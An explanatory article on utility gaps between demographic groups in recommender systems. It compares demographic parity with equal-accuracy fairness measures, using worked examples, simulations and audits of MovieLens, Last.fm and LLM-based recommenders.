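# Utility gaps between demographic groups in personalised recommendation when true preferences differ

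## How a recommender estimates preferences and what a utility gap is

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse. Job boards, online shops, music services and social media feeds all depend on such systems. The lists differ between users because the system estimates what each person wants, mostly from behaviour such as clicks, ratings, viewing time and job applications.

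That estimate, and the list of recommendations based on it, can be better for some people than for others. There is a utility gap between demographic groups when recommendations are worth less, on average, to one gender, age group or ethnicity than to another. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) surveys methods for dealing with such differences. It gives the example of a job recommender built on past careers, which can steer one gender towards lower-paid and stereotyped jobs. The survey distinguishes fairness to users from fairness to providers, the sellers and creators whose items the system recommends.

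If all groups had the same preferences, a utility gap would mean that the group with lower utility was served worse. When preferences differ, a system can treat everyone identically and still serve one group badly. A measured gap can also remain when every group gets the best the catalogue offers.

### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Large recommenders work in stages because an accurate model is too slow to run on millions of items before a page loads. The first stage, retrieval, uses a faster method to cut the catalogue down to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The documentation of X's feed code (X, 2026) describes this stage for posts from accounts the user does not follow. One model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers match the user's most closely.

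Slower models then work on the survivors. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, describe the standard arrangement with a job site as their example. For each candidate job, one model predicts the probability that this user will view it, another the probability of a click, another the probability of an application. The last step multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the items in order of the total:

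score = w(view) × P(view) + w(click) × P(click) + w(apply) × P(apply)

The served weights, w, determine how much a likely click counts relative to a likely application. Engineers choose them by trial and error or by automated search over live experiments, and they usually choose one set for all users. According to Hsu and colleagues, companies including Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Pinterest and Spotify have stated or suggested that they use some version of this weighted sum. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* that LinkedIn predicts actions such as lingering on a post past a set time and liking, commenting or sharing, and that business rules adjust the list after the weighted sum has ordered it. X's documentation lists fifteen predicted actions, including blocking the author and reporting the post, both of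 which have negative weights.

The weights are only a rough guide to what users value, because they also depend on how rare each action is. The seven predicted outcomes in *UniRec* (2026), a study of how to combine such predictions, have rates in the data between 0.2% and 38.2%, and an outcome that almost never happens needs a large weight to move the ranking at all. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's code and so a second-hand source, reports a weight of 0.5 on a predicted like and 5 on a predicted reply, and says rarity is one of the reasons stated in the code. Platforms also change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

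Newer designs make the stages less distinct. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from ByteDance's e-commerce team, runs retrieval and two rounds of ranking inside one model, and *UniRec* replaces the fixed sum with a learned model. These systems still have to combine several predicted outcomes into one ranking, and a learned combination can favour some users' preferences just as fixed weights can.

Many of the predictions rest on collaborative filtering, which uses only the record of who reacted to which items and ignores what the items are. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, describe the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, nearly all of it empty. One method finds users whose rows resemble yours and averages their ratings of an item you have not tried. Another, matrix factorisation, assigns every user and every item a short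 list of numbers and adjusts them until multiplying a user's list with an item's list roughly reproduces the filled cells. It then fills the empty cells with the same multiplication. Either way, your predictions come largely from other people's behaviour. This works well for someone with a long record and common tastes, but less well for someone with a short record, which is why LinkedIn adds a summary of each member's profile to its model. Hertel and colleagues found that the summary improved one standard accuracy measure by more than 2% for members with fewer than ten recorded actions. Collaborative filtering can also work badly for a small group with tastes of its own, because there are few similar people to learn from.

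### What users do and what they value

An observed signal is anything the system records about a user's reaction to an item. Some signals are explicit, like a star rating, but most are implicit, like a click or a purchase. A true preference is what the user actually values, which the system does not record. How good a signal is depends on the setting. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that a click may be fair evidence of usefulness in web search but poor evidence in news, where the headline alone may have told the reader enough.

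Companies nonetheless judge their systems by behavioural signals. LinkedIn's new feed model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%, and ByteDance reports a 9.74% rise in the value of goods sold. These are real effects on behaviour, but they don't show whether users got more of what they value. A few studies have asked users directly.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown to each of 806 American users in February 2023, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Twitter's ranking has a large effect on how long people stay on the site, but users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher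 than the latest tweets. They rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

A later study suggests a reason. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American X users about their basic values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow reflected their values, whereas posts that the algorithm was likelier to amplify tended to conflict with them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Replies seem to cause much of this mismatch, although they made up just 6.8% of interactions, because people often reply to what annoys them. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that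 people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms take all of it as a desire for more. X's former head of product has since said that the site no longer favours replies in the same way. The mismatch was stronger among Democrats than among Republicans. Party is not a demographic category in the usual sense, but the finding shows that one signal can misrepresent two groups' preferences by different amounts.

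Asking people doesn't fully solve this problem, because a survey answer is also behaviour. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should put first. Their answers may partly express what they value on reflection and partly what they think a sensible person would say.

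The gap between signal and preference does not always do much harm. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the French public employment service, models what a job application is evidence of. In the model, a person applies when the job's utility exceeds a threshold, which rises as the chance of being hired falls because failed applications take time and hurt. The probability of applying therefore depends only on how far the job's utility exceeds the threshold, while the value of being shown the vacancy also depends on the chance of getting the job. If a person is equally likely to apply for two vacancies, but has a 10% chance of getting one and a 40% chance of getting the other, the second is worth four times as much to them in this model, and their application record doesn't show the difference. In two randomised field experiments, ranking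 by predicted applications did only modestly worse than ranking by expected value, although the model suggests a noticeable difference. Both comfortably beat the systems already in use. An application takes effort, which probably makes it a better signal of preference than an angry reply.

### Raw gap, shortfall and error gap

Utility is how much a recommendation is worth to the user who gets it, judged by that user's true preferences. Hsu and colleagues make this precise by assuming that each group g has true weights, w*(g), for the outcomes the system predicts. A recommendation's utility is then the expected sum of those outcomes, weighted by w*(g). People use "gap" for three different quantities, so each needs its own name.

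The raw gap, the difference between two groups' average utility, is the gap most commonly computed. Ekstrand and colleagues describe taking whatever quality measure the system's owners already use, such as click rate or nDCG (a ranking score between 0 and 1 that is higher when relevant items are near the top of the list), and averaging it for each group instead of over everyone. A published raw gap is therefore usually a gap in a proxy for utility.

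The shortfall is how far a group's utility lies below the best that the same catalogue could give that group. It compares the group with its own best case and ignores how other groups are doing. Because the benchmark is the whole catalogue, a shortfall includes losses at the retrieval stage: a job that never reaches the ranking models cannot come first, whatever the weights. Write U for a group's utility, B for its best attainable utility and S = B − U for its shortfall, and the raw gap between groups 1 and 0 splits into two parts:

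U₁ − U₀ = (B₁ − B₀) + (S₀ − S₁)

The first bracket is the utility gap that would remain if both groups received their best lists. The second is the difference between the groups in how far the system's lists fall short of the best ones.

The error gap is the difference between groups in how accurately the system predicts their preferences. It can exist without affecting what people see, as long as the errors don't change the order of the items.

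### Two jobs, two groups

Suppose a site has one slot to fill and two jobs to choose from. Job A has a click probability of 0.5 and an application probability of 0.1. Job B has a click probability of 0.2 and an application probability of 0.3. These probabilities are the same for every user, and the system predicts them exactly.

Group 1 makes up 80% of users and weights clicks at 0.8 and applications at 0.2, perhaps because its members are mostly browsing. Group 0, the other 20%, has the weights reversed. The system applies the population-average weights to everyone, which are 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 for clicks and 0.32 for applications.

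| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Click probability | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Application probability | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| System's score (weights 0.68, 0.32) | 0.372 | 0.232 |
| Utility to group 1 (weights 0.8, 0.2) | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Utility to group 0 (weights 0.2, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Job A wins, so everybody gets job A. Group 1 receives 0.42, its best outcome. Group 0 receives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the raw gap is 0.24. Had each group got its better job, the utilities would have been 0.42 and 0.28. So 0.10 of the gap is group 0's shortfall, and the remaining 0.14 would persist even then, because neither job gives group 0 as much as job A gives group 1. (Setting 0.42 against 0.28 also presumes that the two groups' utilities lie on one scale, which is a large assumption.)

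The error gap is zero here, but a positive one could be just as harmless. If the system estimated group 0's probability of applying to job B as 0.4 instead of 0.3, its predictions would be worse for group 0 than for group 1, but job A would still come first and nobody's utility would change.

The harm is also hard to spot on the usual dashboards. Average utility over all users is 0.372, about 5% below the 0.392 they would get if each group were recommended its better job. Group 0 bears the whole loss, which is more than a third of the utility it could have had. An auditor would find click rates of 0.5 and application rates of 0.1 in both groups.

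Group size is only part of the explanation. Job A leads on clicks by 0.3 and job B leads on applications by 0.2, so job A ranks first whenever the weight on clicks is above 0.4. The average weight drops below 0.4 only if group 0 makes up more than two thirds of users, so with two groups of equal size, everyone would still get job A. Giving everyone job B would shrink the raw gap to 0.06, now in group 0's favour, but would leave group 1 with a shortfall of 0.20.

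Oddly, members of group 0 in the example care much more about applying than others do, yet they apply no more often. This is because Hsu and colleagues assume that people with the same recorded features behave alike whatever their group, and that only the value they place on the outcomes differs. The assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but it also means that nobody could recover the weights 0.2 and 0.8 from click and application data alone.

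### Four views of the problem

Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong in a case like this, and even about whether anything has.

On one view, recommendations should not depend on demographic group. This requirement is called demographic parity, and Kamishima and colleagues added it as a penalty when training recommenders. Recommending job A to everyone satisfies it fully. Yao and Huang object in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017) that parity is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to group. In *Beyond Parity* (2017), they propose measures of whether predictions are equally accurate for every group. The job example also passes that test, because every prediction in it is exact.

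Hsu and colleagues locate the problem in the weighting step, because a single set of weights for the whole population tends to follow the majority. The 0.10 shortfall shows up only under their view. A fourth view locates the problem earlier, in the signals used to estimate preferences. Haupt's *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) considers a system designed to serve users well but with only a noisy signal of whether each user belongs to the majority or the minority type. When the signal is ambiguous, the majority's item is the safer guess. If behaviour is a less reliable guide to some groups' preferences than to others', the weights 0.2 and 0.8 are themselves in doubt, and so is any shortfall computed from them.

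The first disagreement is over whether a system should follow a difference in taste between groups or screen it out. Those who would follow it then disagree about whether the loss arises in prediction, weighting or measurement, and their remedies conflict. Supporters of parity want group membership to have no influence on the ranking. Those persuaded by the two-jobs argument may want separate weights for each group, but Hsu and colleagues themselves decline to take this step because treating users differently based on demographics raises its own legal concerns.

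## The view that recommendations should not depend on demographic group

The two-jobs example took each group's true weights as given, which supporters of demographic parity can dispute. If women apply for fewer engineering jobs partly because schools, employers and earlier job sites steered them elsewhere, their application record partly reflects that steering. A recommender trained on the record shows women fewer engineering jobs, so they apply for fewer, and the next version of the system learns from those applications. Following each group's recorded tastes would then widen a difference that women may never have chosen.

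The argument is strongest for job and course recommendations. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, but job recommendations can affect income for years, and course recommendations affect which jobs a student can apply for later. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) say the choice of view depends on the domain. Many occupations that one gender once dominated are now more balanced, so career data may overstate how far the groups' preferences differ. Where differences have changed little, they think it may be better to trust the data and check that the system works equally well for each group.

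Steering still happens. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four leading language models to advise equivalent male and female job candidates on negotiating an offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to the women and gave more priority to flexibility, caregiving and well-being for them than for the men, for whom they emphasised pay, mobility and advancement. Because the candidates were invented, the experiments can't show whether this steering changes what real people come to want.

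### Parity in predicted scores

Demographic parity began as a condition on yes-or-no predictions. Vassøy and Langseth write it as

P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₁) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₂)

where ŷ is the prediction and s is the user's group. For a system that predicts ratings, the equivalent is that predicted ratings have the same distribution in every group, whatever the groups' histories look like.

Deleting the gender column from the data only ensures that two users with otherwise identical records get identical predictions. If men's and women's records differ, their predictions will still differ. Anyone worried that men and women were steered toward different items in the past needs the stricter condition that recommendations be independent of gender, because the records reflect that steering.

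Kamishima and colleagues built that condition into training. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, and *Beyond Personalization* (2019), an overview of research directions, both describe the method. Where ordinary matrix factorisation minimises prediction error alone, theirs minimises, in essence,

prediction error − η × independence

The independence term grows as predicted ratings become less informative about a user's group, and η (eta) sets how much accuracy the designer will give up to increase it. The simplest version, mean matching, pushes the two groups' average predicted ratings together but ignores their spread. If one group's predictions are all 3 while the other's are half 1 and half 5, the averages match and there is no penalty. Two later versions account for spread. One measures how much the two distributions overlap, and the other measures how informative a predicted rating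 is about the user's group, treating ratings as normally distributed.

Two groups can receive completely different lists even when a system scores perfectly on all of these measures. In a catalogue that is half romances and half action films, a system might predict that women will rate every romance 4 and every action film 2, and that men will do the reverse. The predicted ratings then have the same distribution for both groups, but every woman's list opens with romances and every man's with action films. The penalty compares ratings pooled over all items, so it need not prevent steering towards particular items. It can also reduce accuracy, since Yao and Huang found that a parity penalty worsened other kinds of error.

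### Hiding the group from the model

A later approach targets the model's representation of the user, which is the list of numbers that matrix factorisation or a neural recommender assigns to each person. Researchers call a representation neutral if nobody could predict the user's group from it. The approach is attractive because anything the system computes from a neutral representation can't depend on group either.

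The usual way to remove demographic information from user representations is adversarial training. Alongside the recommender, engineers train a classifier to predict an attribute such as gender from each user's representation. They then adjust the recommender so that it predicts behaviour better and the classifier predicts gender worse. They alternate these two steps until the classifier does little better than chance. Some systems have a separate filter for each attribute, which lets users choose what to hide. Other methods don't use adversarial training. For example, *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) directly calculates which part of the representation carries the attribute and removes it.

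Researchers usually judge the result by the classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tend to assume that a low AUC means similar recommendations for the two groups, and Vassøy and colleagues tested this assumption.

They started from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a user's history into a few numbers and reconstructs from them what the user is likely to want. They compared it with three versions built for neutrality. Two, VAERel and VAE2Adv, use classifiers to find which items to add to or drop from a user's history so that it reveals less about the user's group. VAE2Adv adds a second set of classifiers partway through to catch weaker clues that the strongest clues had masked. The third, VAEAfrl*, trains a filter adversarially. The comparison also included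 four crude baselines: the most popular items, random items, the most popular items in the user's own group, and the items that divide the groups most.

The real data were MovieLens film ratings, with about 6,000 users and 3,500 films. The smaller gender group made up 28.3% of users and the smaller age group 23.6%. The synthetic datasets had 4,000 users and 4,000 items by default, with 30% of users in the smaller group. A setting controlled how much the two groups' tastes overlapped, from not at all to completely. The models always made recommendations for users who were not in the training data.

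To measure how well the recommendation lists predicted a user's group, the researchers tested two methods on each user's top 40 recommendations. The first was a neural network that took the list as input, using descriptions of items learned from which ones the same users like. The second, much simpler method calculated the share of each item's past interactions that came from the smaller group, then used the median share across the list as the predictor.

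Neutral training made the groups' lists more alike. On MovieLens, when the AUC for predicting group from representations had fallen to about 0.6, the AUC from lists was approaching 0.5, for both gender and age. Recommendations can therefore reach parity on this measure while group can still be predicted from the representation, and further training for neutrality would probably reduce accuracy for no gain. But two models with the same representation score could vary considerably in how much their lists differed between groups. The method that looked more efficient on MovieLens looked less efficient on synthetic data where tastes overlapped more, and no method brought the median-share AUC close to 0.5 on that data. A representation score gives an upper bound on how much group can influence the list, but it is a poor way to choose between models.

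The list measures also have problems. The neural network missed small differences that the median share picked up, though it did better when tastes differed widely. The popularity baseline applies one rule to everyone, recommending the most popular items each user hasn't already had. But if most women have already seen a popular film, the rule recommends it mainly to men, so the lists still carry information about group. Random lists barely reveal the group, but they got the worst possible score on a measure of whether both groups receive the same items. Supporters of parity therefore have to decide whether they want one rule for everyone or the same items for every group.

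### Adding a pronoun to the prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can recommend items from a written description of a user. To check for bias, a tester gives the model a viewing or job history and asks for a list, then asks again with a word that reveals gender, age or race. Zhang and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this test called FaiRLLM. The survey *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) still defines attribute bias as recommendations that vary with the attribute. Because the history stays fixed, the test detects only bias that the model adds, and would miss bias already in the history, such as the effect of decades of steering on a person's jobs.

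Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested news and job recommendation with three small models and 300 users per dataset. They replaced "this user" in the prompt with a pronoun, or with a role such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". Roles often changed the lists drastically, but on average the lists matched what users clicked on or applied for almost as well as before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.020 for jobs and 0.011 for news. Some drops were larger. When the prompt for one model, Mistral, described the job seeker as a parent of young children, the match fell from 0.393 to 0.324.

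They also exposed a weakness in the usual fairness score, which measures how much the groups' lists differ in their similarity to the neutral list. For news and age, the scores looked nearly perfect because every age group's list was almost equally unlike the neutral one. Telling the models to avoid bias improved the scores by up to 74%, but sometimes went too far. A prompt that named gender and referred to the user as "her" produced a run of stories about women's achievements and women's sport.

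Suppressing a demographic attribute inside a language model can also make its recommendations differ more between groups. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested six families of models on films, books and games, scoring the difference between two lists from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Most scores fell between 0.40 and 0.98. They then suppressed the direction that encoded gender in two models' internal numbers. In one model, this shrank the internal difference between the "man" and "woman" prompts almost eightfold but raised the difference between the film lists from 0.359 to 0.764. Suppression increased the difference between the lists in every condition they tested.

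Some of the change in such tests may be noise, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Rotar and colleagues switched the randomness off. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) uses the same randomness for both prompts. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, instead compare how much answers differ between male and female versions of a résumé with how much they differ when one prompt is repeated. GPT-4o-mini's top-five job lists for the two versions had only about two or three titles in common on average, but the lists also vary when the prompt stays the same, so the low overlap is not by itself evidence of heavy steering. Across the five models they tested, the kind of job suggested differed only a little between the two versions, with a slight tilt towards management for men.

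A list made without demographic information can also favour one group. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods to users who stated their race, mentioned an organisation or activity associated with a racial group, or gave no clue to their race. Stating a race changed the lists strongly, and the indirect mentions changed them less. But the lists for users who gave no clue were closest to those for White users. Hiding race removed the stereotypes but left everyone with recommendations that suited White users best, much as recommending job A to everyone suited group 1.

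### When a changed list is personalisation

If a woman tells a film recommender her gender and the list changes, the new list may be better for her. Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that tests like FaiRLLM count every such change as bias. In one of their illustrations, adding a user's gender to the prompt replaces most of the list, but the new list has as many films the user goes on to like as the neutral one. Adding "teen" as well gives a list close to the neutral one that contains no films the user goes on to like. A similarity test would flag the gender-only list as biased and pass the second list, even though the second is worse for the user.

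Their remedy is to remove every recommended item that the user did not like in held-out data, then compare what remains. They tried this on 150 MovieLens users and 150 Last.fm listeners and concluded that the systems look fairer when judged this way. Their results don't support this conclusion. So few items remain after filtering that every similarity score is close to zero, which leaves little room for a gap between groups. With profiles built from users' top-rated films, the similarity was 0.676 for men and 0.613 for women before filtering, and 0.068 and 0.053 after it. The absolute gap shrank, but relative to the men's score it grew from 9% to 22%. In another setting even the absolute gap grew, from 0.001 to 0.021.

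The objection still stands despite the poor measurement, and newer work has better ways to separate stereotyping from personalisation. One is to check whether accuracy falls when the attribute has less influence. *FAIDER* (2026), a method that adds a fairness signal to a language model's choice of items, sometimes found slightly more of the items users liked than the unmodified model did. The paper infers that the model had been choosing stereotyped items that users didn't want. The evidence is thin, since this measure fell on MovieLens and barely changed on Amazon data.

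Another way is to use people who defy the stereotype. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) does this with 150 invented users, each described by three facts. Fifty fit common stereotypes, fifty are neutral, and fifty contradict them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. A model should serve him as well as anyone if it relies on what he said, but misjudge his preferences if it fills the gaps with stereotypes.

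*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) scores eight speech models separately on unprompted stereotyping and on adapting to a speaker's demographics when asked. Most adapted poorly. Explicitly telling the models the speaker's group improved adaptation but also strengthened stereotypes.

Recommendations that use group membership can serve a group better on average while serving its unusual members worse. In *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), giving a language model a demographic profile made its answers match people's values better for five of seven models, by up to 0.27, but only by making the answers for people with the same profile more alike. The risk to unusual members is a reason to limit the influence of group membership, even for someone who accepts that groups differ.

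### Where the differences come from

Two arguments for this view support different requirements. Rotar and colleagues appeal to equal treatment: users with comparable histories should get similar recommendations, in keeping with anti-discrimination law. This argument requires no theory of where preferences come from, but it does not correct for differences between the histories themselves. The argument from past steering supports full demographic parity only if the groups would want much the same things without that steering, or at least if their recorded tastes exaggerate the difference. If neither is true, parity gives people lists they like less, with no benefit in return.

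Held-out ratings can't test the belief, because the same history produced them. Surveys are only a partial check, since a woman whom everyone steered away from engineering may sincerely report that she doesn't want it. The most direct test would be to change what people see. For several months, a job site could give a random group of users recommendations that gender doesn't influence, either directly or through their records, and then offer all users the same wide choice of vacancies. If men's and women's applications had become more similar in that group than among other users, and the group was at least as satisfied with the jobs they found, that would support the steering argument. The field experiments that Bied and colleagues ran with the French employment service show that randomised trials of job recommendations are practical.

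A failure to converge would be harder to interpret. Seeing different vacancies for a few months can't undo years of schooling, so the gap might persist even if steering had caused all of it. Convergence in job applications would also be weak evidence about music or film, where the groups' tastes may have other origins.

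## The view that every group should get equally accurate predictions

*Beyond Parity*, by Yao and Huang, proposes an alternative to parity because groups may want different things. The system may predict different tastes for different groups, as long as its predictions are equally accurate for each group.

They adapt the idea from Hardt and colleagues, who worked on yes-or-no decisions and proposed comparing only people with the same true outcome. Yao and Huang's running example is a university that recommends courses. Fewer women than men may want to study physics, but among the students who would like a physics course, the system should be as likely to recommend it to the women as to the men:

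P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₁, y = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = s₂, y = 1)

This is the parity condition with y = 1 added, which limits the comparison to people who truly want the item. A matching condition covers people who don't. Equal accuracy is much harder to check than parity, because an auditor can test parity from the recommendations alone, while testing equal accuracy also requires knowing what people want.

### Four measures of unequal error

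For ratings, Yao and Huang compare the groups item by item. Take one course, average the system's predictions for the women who rated it, and subtract the average rating those women gave. The result is the women's average error on that course, which is negative if the system underestimates them. Write e₀ for the average error of the disadvantaged group and e₁ for that of the advantaged group. Each of the four measures compares e₀ with e₁ and averages the result over all items:

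value unfairness = average of | e₀ − e₁ |

absolute unfairness = average of | |e₀| − |e₁| |

underestimation unfairness = average of | max(0, −e₀) − max(0, −e₁) |

overestimation unfairness = average of | max(0, e₀) − max(0, e₁) |

Suppose women's average rating of a course would be 4 out of 5 and men's would be 3. The table gives the four measures for three sets of predictions, along with the parity gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.

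| Prediction for women (true average 4) | Prediction for men (true average 3) | Value | Absolute | Under | Over | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

When the system predicts 3.5 for everyone, absolute unfairness is zero because both groups' predictions are off by half a point. But the errors run in opposite directions, so women miss a course they would enjoy while men hear about one they wouldn't, and value unfairness is 1. Yao and Huang suggest watching underestimation where a missed recommendation does the most harm, as when a top student never hears of a subject she would excel in. Overestimation matters more where people spend a lot of time checking each suggestion. In the last row, the system predicts half a point too low for both groups, so it passes all four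 tests but fails parity.

On any one item, value unfairness equals the sum of underestimation and overestimation unfairness, and absolute unfairness can never exceed value unfairness. The case Yao and Huang describe, with high absolute unfairness and low value unfairness, is therefore impossible under their formulas.

A larger weakness is that every formula uses group averages. If the system overrates a course by two points for half of the women and underrates it by two points for the other half, the women's average error is zero. A system that predicted the women's average rating of each course for every woman, and the men's average for every man, would score zero on all four measures, but a woman who loves physics would get the same list as every other woman.

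### How honest ratings produce unequal errors

Yao and Huang's main finding is that errors can differ between groups even when everyone rates honestly. One cause is population imbalance, where some kinds of user are rare in the data. The other is observation bias, where some kinds of user seldom rate some kinds of item, often because nobody recommended those items to them.

To study the two separately, they simulated 400 students and 300 courses. The four types of student were women and men who enjoy science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and women and men who don't. Each course was a STEM course, one that appeals to most women or one that appeals to most men. The table shows the version with both problems and gives the three probabilities in the order women's courses, STEM, men's courses.

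| Student type | Share of students | Chance of liking a course | Chance of rating a course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 40% | 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 10% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.5, 0.35 |

In the balanced version, each type made up a quarter of the students, and every student had a 0.4 chance of rating any given course. A like counted as +1 and a dislike as −1, so a student with a 0.8 chance of liking a course had a true expected rating of 0.6. Yao and Huang trained ordinary matrix factorisation on the ratings, then compared its predictions for unrated courses with the true expected ratings.

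Population imbalance makes predictions less accurate for rarer types of student because matrix factorisation minimises the total error over all ratings, which gives common types more weight. Four out of five women in the unbalanced version don't enjoy STEM. If a woman likes the courses that most women like, the safest guess is that she doesn't enjoy STEM, which is wrong for the one in five who do. Observation bias leaves the system with too little evidence to correct the guess. Women who don't enjoy STEM rate a fifth of the STEM courses, while men who don't enjoy it rate half of them.

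Either problem alone made the predictions less fair on all four measures. Population imbalance did more harm than observation bias, and the two together did the most. The parity gap, however, rose sharply with observation bias but hardly moved with population imbalance, so measuring only that gap would have missed the worse problem.

### Penalising unequal errors

Yao and Huang added an unfairness measure to the quantity that training minimises, as Kamishima and colleagues did with parity. They tested this on the unbalanced simulation and on MovieLens.

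| Penalty | Simulation: squared error | Simulation: value unfairness | Simulation: parity gap | MovieLens: error | MovieLens: value unfairness | MovieLens: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.036 |
| Value | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.041 |
| Parity | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.010 |

In the simulation, the value penalty cut value unfairness by 62% and more than halved the squared error, so there was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The parity penalty narrowed the gap between the groups' average predictions but increased value unfairness, as critics of parity would expect when the groups' true preferences differ.

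The improvement in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the model without a penalty was poor. Its squared error was 0.317, while predicting zero for every student and course would give 0.36, since every true expected rating in the simulation is 0.6 or −0.6. Almost any sensible correction could have helped, and a penalty on overestimation alone reduced the error just as much.

Most of the model's unfairness was overestimation (0.544, against 0.107 for underestimation), which is odd because the example is about women whose interest in STEM goes unnoticed. The model probably overestimates because the simulated students tend to rate courses they like, so the ratings it learns from are higher on average than the ones it has to predict.

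The MovieLens test covered 2,953 users and 1,006 films from five genres that women and men rate differently. Women in this sample rated an average of 55 romances and 52 action films, while men rated 37 romances and 83 action films. The value penalty reduced value unfairness from 0.234 to 0.223, or about 5%.

The two experiments measure accuracy against different data. In the simulation, Yao and Huang know every student's true opinion of every course, including unrated ones. For MovieLens they have only the ratings that people chose to give, mostly for films they had chosen to watch. The held-out ratings come from the same choices as the training ratings, so they contain little information about the films that women avoided or never came across, which are the films a recommender has to choose among.

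Some of the MovieLens figure of 0.234 is probably noise that no penalty could remove. Individual predictions there are typically off by nearly a full star, so for a film with four held-out ratings from women, the average error can easily be half a star by chance. Yao and Huang warn that their penalties don't always carry over to new predictions when ratings are sparse. They also assume that ratings reflect true preferences, which may not hold if, for example, a student marks down a course because the class was unwelcoming.

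### Audits by age, gender and country

Most evidence about real users comes from offline audits, which compare groups using stored data, without showing anyone new recommendations. The auditor hides part of each user's history, trains a recommender on the rest, and scores each user's list by how near the top the hidden items appear. The auditor then averages the scores by group. These scores measure ranked lists rather than predicted ratings, but they serve the same purpose of showing whether the system predicts some groups' choices better than others'.

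The early audits used two public datasets, MovieLens-1M (a million film ratings by people who had joined the site by 2000) and Last.fm listening records for about 359,000 people. Ekstrand and Pera (2017) ran several standard algorithms on both datasets in *The Demographics of Cool*, which followed an audit of satisfaction with the search engine Bing. Scores were broadly similar across groups, though several algorithms did moderately better for the largest groups.

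The items that a standard test hides from the system are mostly popular ones, so a system can score well by recommending whatever is popular. When Ekstrand and Pera used a method designed to neutralise this effect, several of the smaller groups scored substantially higher than the larger ones, particularly when users were grouped by age. The researchers left open which test comes closer to users' real experience. This complicates any attempt to equalise accuracy, because the choice of test can reverse which group is behind.

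The full study, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), found demographic differences in both datasets, and the better-served group was sometimes, but not always, the larger one. An analysis notebook from Boise State University, where Ekstrand and Pera worked, tested whether the gender gap in MovieLens arises because men rate more films and long histories are easier to learn from. After accounting for the nDCG expected from the number of films a user had rated, the notebook still found higher scores for men and differences between age groups.

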